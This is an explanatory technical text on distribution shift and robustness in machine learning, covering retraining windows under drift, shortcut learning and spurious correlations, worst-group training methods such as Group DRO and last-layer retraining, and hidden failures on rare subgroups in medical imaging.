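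A lender that retrains will see that applicants at exactly 600 rarely repay, and will raise the cut-off one point at a time until it reaches 625. It stops there because the applicants who now gather at the cut-off have original scores from 575 to 625 and just over half of them repay, so rejecting them would add more errors than it removed. A lender that anticipated the tricks would choose 650, which everyone with an original score of at least 600 can reach and nobody below 600 can. It would make no errors, but reliable applicants with original scores between 600 and 649 would have to use tricks to get a loan they deserve.

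The example assumes that applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If they raised their scores by paying off debts, they might become more likely to repay, and the lender would have no reason to discourage them.

### Retraining, windows and models built for drift

The usual response to drift is to retrain on a sliding window of the *n* most recent examples. A short window gives noisy estimates and a long one gives outdated ones. For a simple case, suppose a model estimates a rate that moves by δ per case, and that single outcomes have variance *v*. The examples in the window are on average about *n*/2 cases old, so the expected squared error is

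$$\frac{v}{n} + \left(\frac{\delta n}{2}\right)^2$$

which is smallest at *n* = (2*v*/δ²)<sup>1/3</sup>. For a rate near 20% that moves by two points per 1,000 cases, the best window is about 930 examples. If the rate moves eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of that. The formula assumes steady drift. With yearly seasons, a short window can leave out the season that is about to return, and Vela and colleagues found that a neural network for weather had larger periodic errors when trained on three months of data than on a full year.

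A window also discards examples that may still be correct. *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) points out that remedies for concept drift may not suit data drift, which leaves the true boundaries between classes unchanged. After concept drift, however, relying on old examples can cause errors. Some tabular models predict from the stored examples most similar to the new one, and *TabDivER* (2026) observes that these examples can have outdated labels.

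Engineers often reserve their latest data for choosing between versions of a model, which leaves a gap in time between the training data and the test data. Training on the latest data instead is sometimes enough to improve accuracy. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, closed this gap on the *TabReD* datasets and improved performance by 1.6% on average across three kinds of model.

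How often to retrain depends on the data. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine streams, where each example became available for learning only after the models had been tested on it. They updated tabular foundation models by replacing the labelled examples in the context. The table shows how accurate one such model, TabICL, was when it received the newest examples at different intervals.

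| Stream | After every case | Every 10 cases | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather records | 81.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Smart-meter readings | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Artificial data with sudden drift | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 91.7% |

The same schedule can lower accuracy by one point on the weather records and by almost 20 points on the meter readings. Keeping only the newest examples worked about as well as two more elaborate ways of choosing them, with differences of at most 0.6 points on the two streams compared in detail. But on the meter stream with long label delays, selecting among older examples helped. Delayed labels lowered the accuracy of every kind of learner.

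Across the nine streams, the best foundation model averaged 86.9%, against 81.0% for the best method that updates its own parameters. The foundation model took 167 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, while conventional tree ensembles took under 10 on an ordinary processor. An earlier paper, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), found that a foundation model degraded substantially under concept shift and recommended tree-based models for general use. Its tests drew on *WhyShift* and *TableShift*, which mostly compare places and groups and provide no stream of new examples. The two results are compatible if much of the foundation model's advantage on the streams comes from continual updating.

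Other models are designed to anticipate drift. Helli and colleagues trained Drift-Resilient TabPFN on artificial tables in which the strength of causal links changes over time, so that it learns to continue a trend beyond its last labelled examples. On 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. In the stream tests by Verma and colleagues, it averaged 83.8%, three points more than an ordinary model of the same size and design. Newer models not built for drift scored higher.

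Nguyen and colleagues found no such benefit on their 14 datasets, where the drift-resilient version did 1.4 points worse on average under shift. Three datasets on which it did clearly worse contain images that differ in style, content or background but have no trend over time. The gains therefore seem to depend on drift that follows a pattern visible in the training data.

Retraining can make a neural network lose older abilities as it learns from new data, and automatic retraining gives attackers a regular opportunity to insert harmful examples. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these.

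Retraining can also go wrong when the model has influenced the new data. In a hypothetical hospital, 30% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms deteriorate. A model raises an alert for any risk above 20%, so doctors treat these patients early, and only 10% deteriorate. After retraining on these records, the model estimates the risk at 10% and stops raising alerts. Without early treatment, the rate returns to 30%. The next retraining then restores the alerts, so retraining more often only speeds up the cycle.

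To break this feedback loop, the hospital has to record which patients received an alert and early treatment, and train the model to predict what would happen without them. This requires data on some comparable patients who did not get the treatment. A lender has a similar problem with rejected applicants, but it can approve a small random share of them to see whether they repay.

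## Spurious correlations

A hypothetical classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photographs of each. The animal's shape predicts the label correctly in only 90% of the photographs, because some animals are distant or half hidden. The background predicts it correctly in 95%, because most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Shape is the core feature because it correlates with the label wherever people will use the classifier, while background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label only in some settings.

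A model that uses only the background scores 95% on held-out photographs, and a model that uses only shape scores 90%. In a new collection where background and animal are unrelated, the shape model still scores 90% but the background model scores 50%. If 95% of the animals stand on the "wrong" ground, the background model scores 5%.

Using shape as well as background does not improve accuracy. If their errors are independent, the two features disagree on 14% of the training photographs, and the background is right in about two-thirds of those. The most accurate rule for the training distribution is therefore to always follow the background. That rule also scores highest on a test set from the same source.

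Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Such correlations usually enter the data by accident, though an attacker can plant one to create a backdoor.

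The cow example is a Y|X shift because the probability of "cow" given a particular shape and background changes. If shape determined the label in every photograph, that probability would stay the same. The shift would then be a pure covariate shift, with more cows on sand, and the ideal rule would not change, but a model that had learned to rely on the background would still fail.

### Why training uses features it does not need

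Networks rely on backgrounds even when shape alone would be enough to predict every label. One explanation is that when several features predict the label, a network tends to learn the simple ones, which are easier to fit. A patch of green, for example, is easier to learn than the outline of a cow from every angle. Delzer and Bender name background textures, colour casts and watermarks as typical features of this kind.

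Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that classifiers learn shortcuts even without this advantage. They studied tasks in which the core feature determines the label, a linear classifier can predict the label from that feature alone, and the spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label. The trained classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, for two reasons.

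Geometric skew is one reason that classifiers rely on spurious correlations, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. It affects the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They observed in image data that classifying a large group this way takes larger weights than classifying a small one. They did not prove why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

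Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the core feature by *w* and the background by *s*. The background counts as +1 if it matches the animal and −1 if it does not. Among 950 animals on their usual background, the hardest has a core value of only 0.2. Among 50 on the other background, the hardest has a core value of 1. The classifier must satisfy

$$0.2w + s \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w - s \ge 1$$

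Using the core feature alone requires *w* = 5. Using both features requires only *w* = 1.67 and *s* = 0.67, a combined size (√(*w*² + *s*²)) of 1.8, so the maximum-margin classifier uses both. It classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies any new animal on the wrong background with a core value below 0.4. For example, an animal with a core value of 0.2 scores 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67, or −0.33.

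Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let *ρ* be the size of the weights needed to classify only the minority examples, divided by the size needed to classify all of them, using core features alone in both cases. Then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

As the minority shrinks, *ρ* approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background then lowers a score by 2, which can turn a safe margin into an error. As the correlation disappears, *ρ* approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches 0, so the classifier ignores the background. The lower bound is uninformative when *ρ* is above 1/4.

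The other reason, statistical skew, comes from how training proceeds. Suppose every animal has a core value of exactly 1, which removes the geometric skew, and a share *p* of them stand on the matching background. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, where every example contributes equally to the gradient. The background weight therefore initially rises *p* − (1 − *p*) times as fast as the core weight, or 0.9 times as fast when *p* is 95%. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so training takes a very long time to undo this early rise in the background weight.

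With an exponential loss, the background weight levels off at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), here about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time *t*. The background's relative influence therefore shrinks as 1/ln *t*. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one in which the spurious feature matched the label and one in which it contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, both for handwritten digits and for small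 colour photographs.

The theorems cover linear classifiers on easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too. They leave open whether a single remedy could address every mechanism. Longer training alone would not, because it slowly reduces the effect of statistical skew but not that of geometric skew.

### Shortcuts in medical images

The best-known medical case is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. According to Delzer and Bender, the model based its predictions on marks in the images that differed between hospitals, not on the lungs. The marks helped predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than others.

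A hypothetical example shows how much such a mark can raise a model's measured performance. Two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 5% at the second. A model that uses only the hospital's mark scores every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second. Its AUROC is 0.75 on the pooled images but only 0.5, or chance, within either hospital. Pooling the data, which should make the training set more varied, has created the shortcut.

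Medical treatment can also leave visible signs that models use as shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of images of collapsed lungs, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so a model that relies on it does best on patients already being treated and can miss those who still need a diagnosis. Delzer and Bender also mention cancer detectors that learned the staining patterns of particular laboratories.

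A randomly split test set cannot reveal any of these shortcuts. Testing at another hospital may reveal a shortcut, but only if the shortcut is missing or misleading there.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

If testers know which feature to suspect, they can look for the failure directly. The standard benchmark for this is Waterbirds, whose makers put most of the waterbirds on water backgrounds and most of the landbirds on land. In the training images, background and label agree 95% of the time, according to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025). The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the main measure is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

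$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(X) = Y \mid G = g\big)$$

where *G* is the group an example belongs to. A model that used only the background would average 95% on data like the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero, since it would misclassify every bird on the unexpected background.

Real networks are less extreme. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary training on Waterbirds gives 84.1% average accuracy and 69.1% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the figures are 95.0% and 57.6%.

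Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined, and it treats the makeup of each group as fixed. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing remedies fell considerably.

### Training for the worst group

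Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to this problem in 2020, makes the worst group the target of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead solves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid G = g\big]$$

The procedure computes the loss for each group, increases the weight of the groups with the highest losses, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats.

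In the cows and camels example, the background rule has an average error of 5% but misclassifies every animal in the minority groups. The shape rule misclassifies 10% of every group. Ordinary training favours the background rule, whereas Group DRO favours the shape rule, which lowers average accuracy by five percentage points for as long as the background stays informative.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must have recorded the background as well as the bird. It also gives no direct protection to groups that nobody recorded. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission causes a problem. If Group DRO ignores that group, either the ordinarily trained model was already as good by Group DRO's own measure, or some Group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would.

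Partial labels can still help despite this proof. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, Gourabathina and colleagues revealed one identity group at a time and then tested on all of them. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%, while average accuracy fell from 92.3% to about 89%.

### Retraining the last layer

A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only a classifier's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. This can work because a network can learn the core feature but give it little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that networks that rely on backgrounds often still represent the core features.

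The method, also known as deep feature reweighting, starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. Engineers freeze everything except the last layer, then retrain that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. When cows and camels are equally common on grass and sand, the background predicts the animal correctly only half the time, so relying on it doesn't make the retrained layer more accurate. On standard benchmarks, the method matched or beat more complicated ones. On large networks trained on ImageNet, it reduced reliance on background and texture after a few minutes of training.

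Only the balanced set needs group labels, so a few hundred labels may be enough, whereas Group DRO needs one for each training example. But if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, retraining the last layer can't add it.

Other methods are designed to avoid group labels. Just Train Twice trains a first model, assumes that the examples this model gets wrong come from minority groups, and gives them more weight when training the final model. The table compares what each method requires.

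| Method | What it changes | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The objective, which becomes the loss on the worst group | All training examples |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer, fitted again on balanced data | A small balanced set |
| Just Train Twice | The weight of examples that a first model got wrong | None in training, but usually a validation set for tuning |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | The training data, which gain altered images | None |

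The tuning labels required in the third row matter a great deal. In the figures that Gourabathina and colleagues compiled, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set but only 71.2% without them. On CelebA it fell from 81.1% to 48.3%, below the accuracy of ordinary training. The higher figures come from earlier publications and the lower ones from a new implementation, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

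Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, a method that finds the directions in a network's features where its errors concentrate and corrects the last layer only along those directions. It reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA without group labels.

### How the remedies compare

Developers usually test a method on data with enough minority examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender compared five remedies for image classifiers under harder conditions, with little training data and an extremely strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. A hospital with a few hundred scans from one machine would face much the same situation.

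Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the model's decision flips, then adds such altered images to the training set. For example, if changing only the grass to sand changes the model's prediction from "cow" to "camel", adding the altered image with the label "cow" weakens the correlation between background and label.

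Two aspects of the study favour this result. Bender was the lead developer of the winning method, and the study used Group DRO to correct an already biased model, although engineers normally use it from the start of training. The practical findings depend less on these aspects. Every method except the winner needed group labels, which Delzer and Bender tried to produce automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that each decision depended on. The clustering worked poorly when features were complex or minority groups were very small. Having so few minority examples for validation also made the choice of a method's settings unreliable.

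On another benchmark, DomainBed, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised algorithms on all seven datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the benchmark, whose datasets each come from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between groups, so a method that uses group labels can find and suppress it. In DomainBed, the changes are subtle and spread over many features. The same study shows that more training data can sometimes greatly reduce the accuracy lost to a spurious signal. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, a model trained in the ordinary way on 500 images scored 69.0% after the colours changed, 13 points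 below a model trained only on grey images. With 2,000 images, it scored 90.0%, 3 points below.

### Vision-language models

General-purpose models that answer questions about images can learn spurious correlations, such as between umbrellas and rain, even without a single training label that a background could correlate with. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether they do in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, starting from models' mistakes instead of guessing which correlations to test.

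Researchers took 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, such as a sunny scene with and without an umbrella. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cases, each with one original image.

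All 15 tested models did worse than random guessing on the original images. The best scored 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The selection exaggerates this gap because the original images were chosen from those a strong model got wrong. Cases can also pass the final filter by chance. A model that is right half the time on both sets of ten images will show a gap of at least 30 points about 13% of the time. Models not used in the selection give a fairer estimate. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 85.5% on ordinary questions but 50.0% on the generated images with the spurious feature. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

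Asking GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Step-by-step reasoning alone helped less. Training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on original images for others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something that applied beyond the correlations in its training images. However, the test set had only about 25 questions, and the model's overall performance fell by 14%. Some correlations are useful evidence on ordinary images, such as umbrellas with rain, and a model that ignores them loses that evidence.

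### The dispute over how common the problem is

In image benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also do better on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers infer from this that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models often relied on spurious features, we would expect those with the highest in-distribution accuracy to do worse on new data, as the background model does in the cow example.

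The inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on how much the correlation changes. The background rule is more accurate than the shape rule wherever the background is right more than 90% of the time. If the background is right in 95% of the training photographs and 92% of the new ones, the background rule scores higher on both. Comparing the two models then shows accuracy on the line, even though the better-scoring model depends entirely on the background.

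In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the main condition is for the spurious correlation to reverse in the new data or become much less informative. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They recommend looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual correlations.

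Their argument removes a reason to think the problem is rare, but it does not show that the problem is common. If most natural shifts leave a correlation largely intact, a model that relies on it will do well in most new settings, and the correlation may not deserve to be called "spurious" there.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for direct evidence of a trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. On tissue slides from several hospitals, they took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, with ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they used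 a training method that forces models to rely on different features.

Plotting all ten networks together after a fixed length of training hid the trade-off completely, which may be why earlier studies missed it. The trade-off also appeared to some extent in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. Engineers who use in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training can therefore miss the versions that would do best on data from other distributions.

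### Subsets where the relation reverses

Averages over a whole test set could hide the problem in another way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which better models do worse. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which new examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset *S* of a given size that solves

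$$\min_{S}\;\operatorname{corr}_f\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big),\;\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)\big)\Big)$$

where the correlation runs across the models *f*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit rescaling used for accuracy on the line. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The researchers kept some models out of the search and used them to check the result. The table shows the largest subsets for which they report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

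| Test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
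| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The X-rays are the only case where the subset makes up more than half of the test set.

Both results can be true because the remaining examples produce the positive trend. In an invented example with 100 patients, the search selects 77. A weaker model classifies 60 of the 77 correctly, and a stronger one 58. On the other 23, the weaker model gets 10 right and the stronger one 20. The stronger model is more accurate overall, with 78 correct to 70, but slightly less accurate on the 77 selected patients.

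A correlation measures how consistently better models do worse on the subset, but not how much worse they do. A correlation of −0.3 means that in-distribution accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation between models on the subset. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data, but the correlations don't establish a claim that strong.

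A more basic worry is that a search through tens of thousands of examples for a subset with a negative correlation is likely to find one. Testing the subset on models kept out of the search partly addresses this. If the subset merely reflected the quirks of the models used to find it, the negative correlation should have vanished for the others. It persisted even when the search and the test used different families of networks, though it became weaker. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set.

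But the check used the same examples as the search, so it does not show that the pattern would recur in new patients or photographs. A reversal also does not prove that a spurious feature caused it. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, since a better model's predictions match them less often, and radiologists have found many doubtful labels in other X-ray collections. But the examples that models misclassified most often showed a correlation near zero, not a negative one, so label errors are unlikely to be the full explanation. This result does not rule them out, because the hardest examples include both wrong labels and difficult images.

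The evidence for a real shortcut is strongest when the subset has a recognisable meaning. For the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest. But the selected patients were not very distinctive. A label for miscellaneous pleural findings applied to 68% of them and 61% of the full set. Most of the other datasets lack the records needed for this analysis, and automatic descriptions of their subsets were inconsistent. A hospital could test the X-ray finding on new patients by choosing the pleural cases in advance and checking whether its most accurate models still do worse on them.

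## Edge cases and rare groups

A model can make errors on edge cases, such as an X-ray of a heart on the right side of the chest, even without a distribution shift. The training set may contain too few such X-rays for the model to learn from, and the test set may contain too few to reveal the errors.

### What a random test can miss

Suppose that one X-ray in 1,000 shows such a heart and that the fictional classifier always gets these wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, well within the half-point margin of error for a test on 10,000 images. The probability that a random test set of *n* images contains no such X-ray is (1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>, or 37% for 1,000 images. Yet a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day sees one of these patients about every five days. A classifier that fails on 50 separate rare kinds of input, each making up one input in 1,000, loses five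 percentage points of accuracy.

To find how large a test must be, write *q* for the failure rate that testers want to rule out. If the true rate were *q*, then *n* independent cases would all pass with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. Testers can rule out *q* with 95% confidence once that probability is at most 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

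Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 test cases without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*q* cases, where *q* is the failure rate to be ruled out, or roughly 4,740 cases for 0.1%.

A model with a low overall error rate can still fail on every member of a particular group. To show that the classifier misreads fewer than 10% of right-sided hearts, testers need 29 X-rays of such hearts, all classified correctly. A random sample would need about 29,000 X-rays to include that many. Testers could instead search the hospital's records for them, if someone had recorded which side each heart was on.

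### Small groups, hidden subgroups and unseen combinations

Rare groups are easiest to handle when the records identify them, as with patients under 16. Engineers can then measure the model's accuracy on the group, collect more data from it, or give its examples more weight, as worst-group training does.

A class can also contain unlabelled subgroups. The label "pneumonia" covers both dense, obvious infections and faint early ones. If no record shows which cases are faint, nobody can calculate a model's accuracy on them.

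Training data sometimes contain every element of an input but never the combination. A classifier may have learned from adults on portable machines and children on fixed ones, but not from children on portable machines. Weighting can't help with such inputs because there are no examples to weight. Their errors belong to the part of the earlier loss decomposition that covers inputs absent from training.

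### Four types of imbalance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put rarity and spurious correlation into one framework. They describe an input *x* by its core features and its attributes *a*, such as the background or the patient's sex, and split the probability of a label *y* into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

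The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same. The other two can mislead a model in four ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** in training, an attribute is much more common with one label than in general.
- **Attribute imbalance:** among training examples with the same label, one value of an attribute is much rarer than another. The model is then less confident of the label when it meets the rare value.
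- **Class imbalance:** one label is much rarer than another, which lowers the probability that the model gives it for any input.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some value of an attribute has no training examples at all but occurs in use.

Each type is formally defined as a shift from imbalanced training data to test data without the imbalance. But the main measure, worst-group accuracy, does not depend on group size, so the results also apply when a rare group is still rare in the test data.

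The benchmark covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with over 10,000 trained models. In its hardest setting, the attributes are unlabelled in both the training and tuning data. Yang and colleagues also tested balancing separately for a network's feature-extracting layers and its final classifier. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy from each, with one dataset as an example. "Best" is the highest score of any method, which slightly overstates how well the methods perform.

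| Type | Balanced features | Balanced classifier | Example | Ordinary training | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 | Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 | Clinical notes (MIMICNotes) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 | Unseen subtypes of animals (Living17) | 27.7% | 33.1% |

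Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all with unseen attributes. The weak result for attribute imbalance is partly because the group-based methods have no attribute labels in this setting and can balance only classes. Labels would not help with unseen attributes, because there are no examples of them to balance. One method did gain over five points on Living17, but it still misclassified about two-thirds of the worst group.

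Worst-group scores are also unreliable when the group is rare. On NICO++, a dataset that lacks training images for some combinations of object and setting, several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs. This suggests the worst group contains only a handful of test images.

Developers without attribute labels can still choose well between versions of a model by picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On average, this gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best choice in hindsight, compared with 15.0 points below when picking by overall accuracy. However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their alarms were false. A hospital that chooses a model for its sensitivity to a rare disease should also check its precision.

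### Hidden subgroups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tests three ways of finding unlabelled subgroups.

The most direct way to check a model on rare subgroups is to list them in advance and label the test set by subgroup. A radiologist labeled 643 hip fractures this way to test a model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the true figure for them could be from about 75% to 97%.

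The same approach showed that hidden failures can have causes other than rarity. On X-rays of bones and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease, although the disease was about four times as common as the hardware. The signs of the disease are subtle, and only 60% of the cases a radiologist identified were labelled "abnormal".

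Another way is to review a model's errors and look for a pattern. A radiologist who did this for a detector of collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the treatment tube already described as a shortcut. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, 0.77 for those without and 0.87 overall. The untreated patients are the ones in danger, but they made up only a fifth of the cases. If all three figures used the same patients without collapsed lungs for comparison, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, rather than 0.87. This discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the subgroups.

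Software can also search for subgroups by clustering images with similar internal features and comparing error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For metal hardware, the shares were 29% and 26%, so the clusters would not have revealed that subgroup.

Each approach can miss subgroups. A list omits whatever its author did not think of, a reviewer may overlook a pattern that occurs only a few times, and clustering finds only subgroups that the network's features already separate. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match developers' records, and proposes a method, CAPRA, for exposing subgroups when those records are incomplete.

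### Images chosen because models fail on them

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) deliberately collected images that classifiers get wrong. Their test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They downloaded images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded an image if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the networks' filter and 80 made the final set.

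A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard images of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Many errors came from backgrounds and textures. Networks labeled images as hummingbirds when only a feeder was present, and the labels they gave a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

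When a test set contains only examples that one model got wrong, another model's score measures how far its errors overlap with the first model's, rather than how often it fails in use. Suppose two models each misclassify 10% of photographs, and a tester keeps only the first model's mistakes. The first model scores zero. The second scores 90% if its errors are independent of the first model's, and zero if they coincide. The errors of 2019 networks overlapped heavily. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, still scored only about 2%.

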